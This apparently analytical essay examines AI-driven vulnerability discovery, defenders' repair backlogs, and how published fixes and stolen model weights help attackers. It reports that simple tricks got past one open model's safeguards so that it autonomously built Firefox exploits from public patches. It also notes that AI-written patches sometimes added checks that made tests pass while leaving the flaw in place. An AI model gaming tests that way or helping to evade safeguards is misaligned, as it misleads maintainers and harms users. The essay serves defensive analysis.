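| Defender patches at least one vulnerability | 25 of 46 | 54.3% |
| Defender patches one and keeps every service up | 11 of 46 | 23.9% |
| Defender does both and nobody gets in | 7 of 46 | 15.2% |

Defenders patched a flaw about twice as often as attackers got in, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The defenders' rate fell slightly below the attackers' when a defence counted as successful only if it also kept every service running, mainly because the defending agents often changed unrelated settings, such as those for remote login, and knocked services out. Requiring that nobody got in lowered the rate further. Neither stricter rate differed from the attackers' by more than chance could explain.

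Balassone and colleagues treat this as near-parity and as evidence against the claim that AI inherently favours attackers. But there were so few matches that either side could still have a sizeable advantage. When defenders had to keep services up, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers' favour.

Much of the defenders' success also came from the attackers' weakness. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, but only seven of those 33 belonged to a team that had patched a flaw and kept everything running. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, usually because neither team captured anything, and only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine.

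A stronger model could change the balance in either direction, and these matches don't show which. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and by the following spring Mythos Preview was completing 32-step attacks. Against attackers that capable, far fewer machines would be safe by default. But a better model should also make fewer of the clumsy repairs that lost the defenders their early lead.

In some ways, defending was easier in the game than on a real network. Defenders had one machine to protect, knew an attack was coming, and could patch the machine without waiting for a vendor. But the two machines were identical, which made defending harder because a team could in principle have studied its own machine to learn about its target. A thief can do the same with open-source software but not with a hospital's private network. The 15-minute limit hurt both sides. A real thief can take weeks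 over an attack, and a defender who starts early enough can test a patch on a copy of the machine and restore the old version if a service fails.

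## Labour: confirming, fixing and prioritising what the model finds

The defending agents in those matches often broke a service while patching a flaw. Software makers have the same problem on a larger scale, because a fix has to work on every user's machine. Checking reports and making safe fixes still take a lot of human labour, and the thief can skip nearly all of it.

### Two different jobs

For every serious finding, a defender has to confirm the flaw, judge how bad it is, and write, test and release a fix. The thief needs only one working exploit, which also proves that the flaw is real. If the model can't produce an exploit, the thief can move on to the next finding, but a defender who did the same might leave a real flaw open.

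The thief has other work to do. An operation needs servers to attack from, people to run it and read what it collects, and a reason to attack the target. Before AI, attackers also had to write each exploit by hand. Murphy and Stone cite research in which this took about three weeks on average, and they argue that attackers ran short of trained people long before they ran short of vulnerable targets.

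A stolen model could do much of this work. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) describe JadePuffer, a ransomware operation from July 2026, as the first documented case of a language model carrying out a whole attack. They expect AI agents to favour attackers in the short term, partly because attacking costs less than defending. But a state that stole a model would still have to decide whom to spy on and how much risk to take. More operations would mean more of these decisions, whereas the defender's work grows with the number of flaws the model finds.

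### Anthropic's backlog

Anthropic publishes the most detailed record of how defenders are coping. It searches open-source software with its Claude models and reports what they find to the maintainers. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
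| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

At least 28,000 candidates, about three-quarters of the total, had neither been reviewed by a firm nor reached a maintainer. About 4,100 confirmed findings had not been sent to maintainers after review. Some were bugs that somebody had already reported, but Anthropic writes that it and its partners are holding back many real ones because they lack the capacity to report them. Maintainers had answered 71% of the reports they received and patched 12%. They had patched a similar share in May, 75 of 530 serious bugs, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down, according to an article reposted on longform.social.

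VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, used the public ledger in which Anthropic tracks individual findings. It counted 217 marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates since then. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers and 193 were still waiting to be sent.

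Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures. The 217 are ledger entries marked "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The larger figure measures repair better, but even by that count, nearly nine in ten reported flaws remain open.

Unlike the duplicate reports on the Linux kernel, the ledger's 1,654 duplicates show only that Anthropic's models found the same bugs more than once. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of the company's own findings. VulnCheck also read these duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the bugs first, which the definition doesn't support.

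Neither count includes flaws that Project Glasswing's partners fix in their own products. In an early update on the project, Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The backlog is therefore better evidence about open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, than about large companies.

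A thief with the same weights could use the model to find many of these flaws again, and most are still open. The ledger wouldn't help the thief much, because Anthropic publishes only a hash of each unfixed finding, a kind of fingerprint that doesn't reveal the details. But Anthropic also holds the details, and a thief who got far enough into the company to copy the weights might copy those too, which would make the search unnecessary.

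### False alarms and minor flaws

Much of that list would be useless to an attacker. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck counted 34 that curl had published, of which curl had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet decided on nine. So about three-quarters of the published reports that curl had decided on were not vulnerabilities.

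On the dashboard, by contrast, 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. But that rate covers only the roughly 17% of candidates that the outside firms reviewed, and it counts bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Curl has also been examined unusually closely, so it probably has fewer serious flaws left than most programs. Models overstate severity too. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

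A false alarm wastes more of a maintainer's time than a thief's. The Atlantic Council describes developers checking every submission to separate dangerous flaws from harmless bugs. A thief can have the model attempt an exploit for each finding and look only at the exploits that work.

Defenders can do some of this sorting before they send a report. Cornelißen's scanning project, KIberschutz, checks each finding and attaches a proof that maintainers can reproduce. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. The project is small and its figures are self-reported, but they suggest that maintainers fix far more findings when someone else has checked them first.

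In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic says it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings, and offers projects free scans. Maintainers then do more of the sorting themselves, but they learn about the flaws sooner, which matters if a thief is already searching for them.

### More than 100,000 vulnerabilities, few of them exploited

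Publicly recorded vulnerabilities (CVEs) for 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a slightly lower count of 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Forecasters had expected far fewer for 2026, judging by the title of Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*.

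A rising count of recorded vulnerabilities can be good news for defenders. A vulnerability is recorded because somebody reported it, and often because a fix exists, so the count excludes flaws that only a thief knows about. The count also rises without any change in the software because more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks exploitation.

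VulnCheck reports that attackers are known to have exploited about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, a steady share that comes to 1,363 so far in 2026. If the share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubles too. Other lists show slower growth. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that additions to the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities rose 37% in a year, while published vulnerabilities rose 105%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*, so the monthly average rose by about two-thirds. All three sources show more exploitation, but none shows it clearly growing faster than disclosure.

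Attackers seem to exploit very few of the vulnerabilities AI finds. They had exploited one of the 1,415 vulnerabilities covered by Microsoft's October release. VulnCheck found that they had exploited two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. In Poireault (2026), *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, a VulnCheck researcher concludes that AI has so far helped people find vulnerabilities more than it has helped them attack.

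The low share of flaws known to be exploited fits the idea that attackers are short of operators and reasons to attack, and already have more flaws than they can use. It is weaker evidence about a state with a stolen model. Lists of exploited flaws include only exploitation that somebody noticed, and a careful state would try to avoid notice and prefer flaws that nobody has reported yet. We would therefore expect a low share whether or not such a state was attacking.

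### A queue of open flaws

Yun and colleagues modelled what happens when discovery, repair and attack all speed up. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat open vulnerabilities as a queue. New ones join it, and each leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it, whichever happens first. Their simplest version has three rates:

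- **Arrivals:** λ new vulnerabilities per unit of time.
- **Repair:** αλ patches per unit of time, so α is the share of arrivals that defenders have the capacity to patch.
- **Exploitation:** βλN exploits per unit of time, where N is the number of open vulnerabilities. A longer queue gives attackers more to choose from.

In the long run, as many vulnerabilities leave the queue as join it. If defenders can't keep up, so that α is below 1, this means

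λ = αλ + βλN

and therefore

N = (1 − α) / β

The arrival rate λ drops out, so the length of the queue doesn't depend on how fast the whole process runs. Attackers reach a share 1 − α of all vulnerabilities before defenders do.

Yun and colleagues start with five arrivals per unit of time, defenders who can patch half of them, and a β of 0.005. They then assume that AI multiplies the rates by four. The last column of the table comes from the balance above.

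| Case | Arrivals | Patching capacity | Exploits in the paper | Exploits by the balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 2.5 |
| AI speeds up everything | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 10 |
| AI speeds up arrivals and attacks only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 17.5 |

The paper's figures look slightly too low. If five vulnerabilities arrive and defenders patch at most 2.5, attackers must eventually exploit the other 2.5. The difference may come from simulating time in steps, and the pattern is the same either way. If everything speeds up fourfold, successful attacks also rise fourfold, but attackers still reach the same share of flaws first. If repair alone does not speed up, α falls from a half to an eighth, and successful attacks rise more than sixfold in the paper and sevenfold by the calculation above.

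The harm in the middle case depends on whether the bugs run out. If they don't, defenders suffer four times as many successful attacks for as long as the contest lasts. If a program has only 1,000 flaws, attackers exploit about 500 of them with or without AI, but with AI they do it in a quarter of the time. Hinton reports that researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, lean towards a finite supply and expect the surge in disclosures to level off once AI has worked through old code.

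Defenders gain a lot once they can repair flaws faster than they arrive. In another of the paper's examples, 100 flaws arrive per unit of time, and a defender who can patch exactly 100 suffers 6.79 exploits. Doubling the capacity cuts that to 0.29, because the queue is nearly always empty. Open-source projects in 2026 are far from having that much capacity.

The numbers are only illustrative. The first example assumes that attackers exploit half of all vulnerabilities, when the recorded share is 1.4%, and the model gives every flaw the same priority. Yun and colleagues also looked at real repairs of more than 4,000 bugs in 260 open-source projects, where very long delays were fairly common. In simulations based on those records, a defender who adjusted repair effort as the queue changed cut the average number of open flaws by over 90% on the same total budget. Volunteer maintainers can't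 do ten times the work in a bad week, but if AI can write the fixes, they can rent the extra computing power to keep up.

### Whether AI can write the fixes

Automated repair looked promising in the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs, and patched 43 of them.

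A 2026 test on real flaws went much worse. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six recent, complicated, high-impact vulnerabilities. A patch passed only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and changed nothing else about how the program behaved. The researchers varied how much the models could explore the code, whether a checker helped them revise their patches, and how accurate their instructions were.

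Mierczuk and colleagues had predicted that the models would fail or introduce new flaws more than 30% of the time, and the results were worse than they expected. Some patches blocked only a few of the ways to reach the flaw. Others added a check that made the tests pass but left the underlying mistake in place. They conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix them, and that skilled engineers who know the code still have to supervise it.

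Results on six difficult flaws don't show how models do on ordinary ones, and most bugs are simpler. OpenAI has also released stronger models since GPT-5.5. But the researchers' standard is close to the one a maintainer has to meet, and it is far stricter than the thief's. A thief can still use an exploit that works one time in five, but a patch that breaks one in five customers' systems is a disaster. A patch that blocks only half the routes of attack also shows attackers where to look.

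For now, defenders with enough computing power can automate most of the work of finding and confirming flaws, and can generate a first draft of the fix. They can also use the same model to help test that draft by having it attack the patched program as the thief would. But people who know the code still have to decide whether the fix is safe to release, and more computing power doesn't increase their number.

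### Choosing what to fix first

If attackers use only a small fraction of flaws, defenders who could tell which ones would have far less to do. The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued rules for this in June 2026. Cornelißen lists the four questions that federal agencies must now ask:

- Can attackers reach the system from the internet?
- Is the flaw on the list of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Could an attacker automate the whole attack?
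- Would it give the attacker partial or full control?

In the worst case an agency has three days to fix the flaw, and must also check whether somebody has already broken in.

Three of the questions work just as well against a thief with a stolen model, but the second doesn't, because a flaw that the thief exploits in secret won't be on the list. Defenders can partly make up for this by starting with the flaws that the developer's model repeatedly finds and can exploit, though the model may refuse to write exploits for defenders who don't have vetted access.

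Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where more people can help to assess and fix them. More than 90% of the reports it received in recent years were below high severity, so this could take a lot of work off the small group that handles private reports. The thief can read the public reports too, and skilled attackers sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. The change still seems sensible for a project that gets more reports than its people can handle.

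### Organisations with few security staff

Most organisations write little software, and many struggle even to install other people's fixes. Murphy and Stone call them trailing-edge organisations. In the UK government survey they cite, 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Such businesses tend to spend heavily on security only after an attack. They also have less incentive to spend than would be best for society, because customers bear much of the harm when a company loses their data. Cheap AI attacks would therefore reach many of them before they had prepared.

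The usual reply is that these organisations get most of their protection from others. A small firm's phones, browsers and email come from companies with large security teams. When a cloud provider fixes a flaw in its own servers, every customer is protected from it without doing anything. Even a large increase in new vulnerabilities needn't create much more work for customers, because one update can carry hundreds of fixes. Help Net Security expects software maintainers to have about twice as much work, and teams that patch live systems to have a steady load through the end of 2026.

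Murphy and Stone agree that spending by companies like Apple and Google benefits their users, but point out that many of those users also run home-made software and unusual systems that no vendor maintains. The argument that vendors' spending protects users is convincing for a firm that does everything in a web browser, but much less so for a hospital with its own servers and old medical equipment, or for anyone who sets up a secure cloud service badly.

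Relying on a few large providers also helps a thief who has few operators, because breaking into one provider can give access to thousands of customers. Murphy and Stone mention that hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft in 2023, and that a US government review partly blamed the company's "inadequate" security culture. Large providers are still much harder to break into than the average hospital, so moving to the cloud probably helps most small organisations.

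The risk to the rest depends on what the thief wants. A state that keeps its stolen copy secret has little reason to attack a local bakery, even if the attack would cost little. Hospitals, water utilities and small suppliers to the armed forces can't assume they will be ignored.

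## How a published fix helps the thief

A fix protects a machine only once it is installed, but attackers can study it as soon as it is published, and the changed code shows them where the flaw was. Security researchers use the term N-day for a flaw that is public but not yet fixed on every machine. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix for the flaw it used (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, 2026). With a frontier model, an attacker can now have an exploit on the day the fix is published.

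### From the fix to the flaw

Suppose a program has room for a name of 64 characters, and a programmer notices that a longer name would spill into the neighbouring memory. The fix is one new line that rejects names over 64 characters. Anyone who compares the two versions can work out that the old one accepts names that are too long.

Real fixes are seldom this plain. An attacker first has to find the security fix among a busy project's many changes, and the project may describe it vaguely. The attacker then compares the code before and after the fix to see what the programmers thought was wrong, and looks for an input an outsider controls, such as a web page, that would make the old code fail. If the input crashes the old version but not the new one, it has almost certainly hit the right flaw. The attacker still has to turn the crash into an exploit, and the fix helps least with that.

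A published fix helps attackers even when the source is closed. The maker has to send users a new binary, and an attacker can compare it with the old one to see which functions changed.

Few people used to be able to turn a fix into an exploit quickly. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. A model can read every change a project publishes and test its guesses by running the versions from before and after the fix. It can also skip most of the search by starting at the line the fix changed. Without the fix, one of the hard flaws in the imaginary program takes about a thousand runs to find, which would cost $20,000 at the price of the OpenBSD search.

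Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave six Claude models the fixes for 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, along with copies of the engine from before and after each fix. They ran a similar test on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, giving the models binaries, reconstructed code and Microsoft's short public notices. The table compares the strongest model with the next best.

| | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
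|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws triggered, of 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox exploits | 8 | 2 |
| Windows flaws triggered, of 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Windows exploits | 8 | 0 |

Mythos Preview triggered its first Firefox flaw in about 12 minutes and built its first exploit in just under an hour. The Firefox exploits ran against the browser's engine alone, so a real attack would also have to escape the sandbox, the barrier between a web page's code and the rest of the computer. The Windows exploits, which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, cost about $2,000 each.

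### What an older copy gains

A defender who moves to a better model may find flaws that the thief would never have found with the stolen copy alone. But once the defender publishes a fix, the thief only has to use the stolen copy to work out which flaw it corrects.

Mozilla found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 may be able to use some fixes to exploit bugs that stronger models had discovered (Antipov, 2026, *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*).

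Xiao and colleagues found that Opus 4.8, given the fixes, triggered about four-fifths as many flaws as Mythos Preview did, but built a quarter as many exploits for Firefox and none for Windows. A fix therefore seems to give a thief most of what is needed to find the flaw, but much less of the skill needed to exploit it. A thief would gain the most if the model was already good at writing exploits when it was stolen.

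When defenders find more flaws, they also publish more fixes, which give the thief more clues. Antipov reports that Mozilla has released more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025. Firefox 159 alone fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them high-severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Flaws still waiting in the maintainers' backlog give the thief no such clue, but users remain unprotected against them.

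Publishing a fix usually leaves users better off if their browsers update within a day or two, but it can leave the owner of a machine that never gets the fix worse off. If the stolen model couldn't have found the flaw without the fix, that machine was safer from this thief before the fix came out.

### Epoch AI's attack on six Firefox releases

Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public code, described as ordinary improvements, before it ships them to users. Researchers at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this delay. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues had found that the model could build complete exploits by itself and that simple tricks usually got past its safeguards.

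*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises an experiment that imitated an unsophisticated hacker. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a Firefox release, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day of the release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version, and it then worked without help (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). It had to build a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

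GLM-5.3 managed this against all six releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. It picked out the security fixes, chose which flaws to use and joined them into an attack. The fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed, and the computing cost about $1,000 per release. A criminal could have used the same attack to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

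In one attempt, the model found an upcoming fix for a memory bug and used the bug to read and change memory inside Firefox. The browser's other protections still blocked its access to the file, so it added more stages to the attack, diagnosing crashes and dropping approaches that failed, until visiting the page was enough to give it access.

The $1,000 figure leaves out setup costs. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, partly to build a realistic offline environment and run early tests. A state might have to spend a similar amount, but only once.

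Every attack on the most recent releases combined a flaw revealed by a public fix with a second, unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 found again in each attempt. The need for a second flaw weakens the experiment as evidence about fixes. The result is still worrying for Firefox, because Mozilla had been searching the browser with frontier models since February, yet a weaker model could repeatedly find a useful flaw that nobody had repaired. Epoch AI reported the flaw, and Firefox 159 fixed it on 27 October. Cornelißen quotes the researchers' guess that this makes such attacks "at least substantially more difficult", but it is unknown whether they would still work.

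Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome would withstand better prompts or a more capable open-weight model, and a stolen frontier model could well be more capable than GLM-5.3. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

None of the providers' safeguards stopped the experiment, including those of Z.ai, the model's developer. The researchers presented the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers.

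### Mozilla's plan to stagger its fixes

Mozilla had already begun to shorten the gap. In July it announced a faster release schedule as an "experiment", according to TechSpot's *Firefox is switching to a faster release schedule*. The new schedule took effect in September, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026), and Firefox now ships updates every week. Mozilla also keeps the reports on fixed bugs private until most users have updated. It has gone back to withholding regression tests until release, Antipov writes. These tests check that an old bug hasn't returned, often by triggering it, which makes them useful to attackers.

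To take over a computer through Firefox, an attacker usually needs at least one flaw that runs code inside a web page's process and another that escapes the sandbox. Mozilla's newest plan is to publish fixes for the two kinds of flaw at different times, so that the public code never reveals both at once. Mozilla hasn't said when this will start. Holley, who explained the plan for Mozilla, says it will need coordination between several parts of the development process and doesn't want it to slow down repairs.

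The plan should work well against attackers who depend entirely on public fixes. It offers less protection from a state that already has a secret sandbox escape and is waiting for the other flaw it needs for a full attack. Epoch AI's latest attacks were roughly like this, since GLM-5.3 took one flaw from the public code and found the other on its own. Staggering will therefore help most if Mozilla's own searches have already removed the flaws that a stolen model could find without hints from public code.

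### Dirty Frag and PHP2Shell

In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it. Kim and the Linux security team agreed to keep the flaws secret until 12 May so that distributors could prepare patches. On 7 May an outsider accidentally broke the secrecy, and Kim published early, before all the patches were ready.

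The outsider, a developer called Trevor, told iTnews that reading a public code change had led to the discovery (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). "Anyone can read code commits," Trevor said. The developer had not used AI and had not known about the embargo.

About a week earlier, the engineer Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to treat AI-found bugs as public, as the kernel's rule now does. He also thought people shouldn't use AI to write patches for secret bugs. Another developer, Greg Dahlman, replied that an embargo lasts at most 14 days, far less time than it takes to train a new model, so what one person shows a model is unlikely to reach anyone else. This reasonably answers the worry about training, but a thief's model doesn't need to have learned about the bug in training if the fix is already in public code. Trevor found the flaw there without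 any model. Cornelißen mentions that in August someone scanned a security fix for the programming language OCaml ten minutes after a maintainer proposed it.

In the PHP2Shell incident, news of two critical flaws in PHP leaked before the fixes were released. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before the fixes were in place.

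By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Security NEXT reported around the same time that US authorities were warning of exploitation. The restrictions may have helped, though attackers might also have needed longer than people feared. A thief learns less from a rumour than from a fix, but a rumour can be enough to help the thief decide which program to search first.

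### How long fixes take to arrive

The wait has two parts. A fix for open-source software may appear in public code before users can install it, and then every machine has to receive the update and, in many cases, restart. The figures below measure different parts of this wait, so they are only roughly comparable. The last row comes from Epoch AI's report as Cornelißen describes it, and the others come from Xiao and colleagues.

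| Software | Wait |
|---|---|
| Firefox, early 2026 | Median of 19 days from public fix to release |
| Windows PCs managed through Autopatch | 7 days from release until 90% of devices are offered the update, and 11 until a forced restart |
| Business software generally | Often many weeks or months |
| Routers and smartphones | Often weeks or months |

Mythos Preview built its eight Firefox exploits in about 12 hours. Even the three days that US federal agencies now have to apply the most urgent fixes would be too long against an attacker that fast.

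Industrial and medical equipment is harder to update. Xiao and colleagues explain that many such devices can be taken offline only at fixed times, or accept new firmware only from the vendor. A power plant or hospital may also have promised not to interrupt its service. The paper gives no average delay, but the wait for the next maintenance window can be much longer than an attacker needs.

Organisations that update slowly often choose which fixes to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in the test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and built a full exploit for one rated unlikely. Those ratings reflect what human attackers could do, so they are a poor guide to what a thief with a frontier model might do.

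### Closing the gap

Releasing more often shortens attackers' head start considerably, even when they can still build an exploit before the fix ships. Suppose fixes enter the public code evenly through the release cycle and ship in the next release, and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit. With a release every four weeks, the attacker has a working exploit for an average of about 12 days before users can install the fix. Weekly releases cut that to 1.8 days, although the attacker still has an exploit before the release for five fixes out of seven.

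Testing limits how much further this can go. If every fix in the example also needs three days of checks in public before it ships, the attacker beats the weekly release every time, by an average of 4.5 days. Skipping the checks would be risky because AI-written patches often break something or leave part of a flaw open.

It is better to publish the fix only when users can install it, as Ament and colleagues recommend where possible. This removes the first part of the wait. Closed-source companies already work this way, but open projects would have to do some of their work in private, without outside reviewers for a while. A state might still get into the private repository, but criminals and most other attackers would no longer see the fix before users can install it.

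Disguising a fix in public code achieves much less. GLM-5.3 recognised Mozilla's security fixes despite their bland descriptions. Xiao and colleagues told Mythos Preview which changes were security fixes but removed the regression tests, and the model still triggered 14 of 18 flaws. The two experiments tested different parts of the disguise, and neither part worked well. Disguising fixes may still slow down attackers with weaker models.

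Holding a fix back leaves users exposed if the thief already knows about the flaw. If the thief has a stolen copy of an earlier model, defenders could estimate this risk by running the same version on the unfixed code. If it often finds the flaw, the thief may well have found it too, and users need the fix immediately. If it never does, publication is probably the greater danger, and the software maker can wait until the fix is ready to ship. A developer that doesn't know which version was stolen, or whether any was, could use the best open-weight model as a rough substitute.

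Once the fix is out, automatic updates do the most to protect ordinary users, especially when they take effect without a restart, as some urgent Windows fixes already can. But companies release updates in stages, because a faulty update sent to every machine at once would break them all. Spreading a release over several weeks made sense when exploits took weeks to write, but it is hard to justify for a serious flaw now.

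Machines that can't be updated quickly need other protection in the meantime. An operator can block outside access to a vulnerable service, as the websites did during PHP2Shell, or switch off the faulty part. With Dirty Frag, switching off the affected parts of Linux also disabled IPsec, which many organisations use to encrypt their network traffic. A hospital that can't replace a device's software for months may be able to put the device on a separate network, so that a thief would have to get past another barrier to reach it.

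## What a head start is worth, and how theft shortens it

Finding vulnerabilities, fixing them and installing the fixes all take time, and defenders have the most time when they get a capable model before attackers do. In 2026 AI companies began deliberately giving defenders this head start. There is now some evidence of what early access achieves, but none from a case where theft is known to have cut it short.

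### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave Claude Mythos Preview to twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of zero-days by then. Many partners had been using it for several weeks, so their head start began in March.

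Within weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

OpenAI launched Daybreak in May with three levels of access, according to the security news site CyberScoop. They ranged from the standard GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was still in preview for specialised work. Ordinary business customers could already use GPT-5.5, so Daybreak mostly gave defenders a model that refused less. It gave them little extra time, which makes Glasswing the better test of a head start.

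### What early access changed

Public vulnerability records provide the best evidence on Glasswing's effects. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 firms that had the model (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that could not get it, because Anthropic's terms bar companies controlled from China or Russia. He counted the publicly recorded vulnerabilities in each firm's products every month from October 2025 to September 2026, and measured how much faster the count grew at the firms with access. This comparison removes the effect of anything that raised both groups' counts by the same proportion.

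| Outcome at firms with access | Compared with | Change after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | Chinese firms | Up about 120% |
| High-impact vulnerabilities disclosed | Chinese firms | Up about 150% |
| Time to fix reported flaws | Other vendors outside China | No detectable slowdown |
| Share exploited within a month | Chinese firms | Down about two-thirds, from 1.4% |
| Number exploited | 26 large firms outside China | No detectable change |

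Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and records the dates, and could rule out a slowdown in fixing of more than about 13%. That is encouraging, but the data cover only flaws that vendors fixed and published. The 13 firms together disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, while Glasswing's partners had found over 10,000 serious ones in the first few weeks. The partners were a larger group, but the difference is big enough that many of their findings were probably still waiting for a fix, as they were in Anthropic's ledger of open-source flaws.

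### Whether Chinese firms are a fair comparison

The Chinese firms differ a lot from Microsoft or Google. Five of them, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two-thirds of the group's vulnerabilities. The 27 best-known Chinese firms each disclosed about five a month before the launch, compared with 29 per Glasswing firm. Chinese law also requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what researchers may share abroad. Adding Russian firms hardly changes the comparison, because the nine in the sample had ten vulnerabilities in total for the year.

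Lasting differences like these don't spoil the method, because it compares growth. Mosk found no sign that China's disclosure rules changed around the launch, and the effect disappeared when he treated the launch as if it had happened a year earlier. Something else happening to large American firms in spring 2026 would be a bigger problem. Glasswing came with usage credits and a lot of publicity, and outside researchers could use the public AI models on the same famous products.

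There is some sign of this. Published finds by the firms' own security teams rose from about four a month per firm to 32, which is strong evidence that access helped. But that increase accounts for only about a third of the total rise, or two-fifths on a broader count. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people with no credited finds in 2024. A few may have worked for other Glasswing partners, but most presumably had no access to Mythos Preview.

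Disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose by only about 40% relative to the 26 large firms outside China, and the evidence that this wasn't chance is weaker. This comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have joined the programme in June. The increase relative to the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later. So 40% probably understates the effect of early access over six months, though the model by itself may have raised disclosures by less than 120%.

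### Why the exploited share fell

When firms disclose more flaws, the share that attackers exploit can fall even if the number of successful attacks doesn't. Suppose a group of firms discloses 400 flaws a month and attackers exploit six of them, or 1.5%. If the firms start disclosing 880 a month and attackers still exploit six, the share drops to 0.7%.

Mosk's figures look very much like this. A 120% rise in disclosures would by itself cut the exploited share from 1.4% to about 0.65%. He estimates that the share fell to about 0.5%, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Mosk also attributes the fall to dilution.

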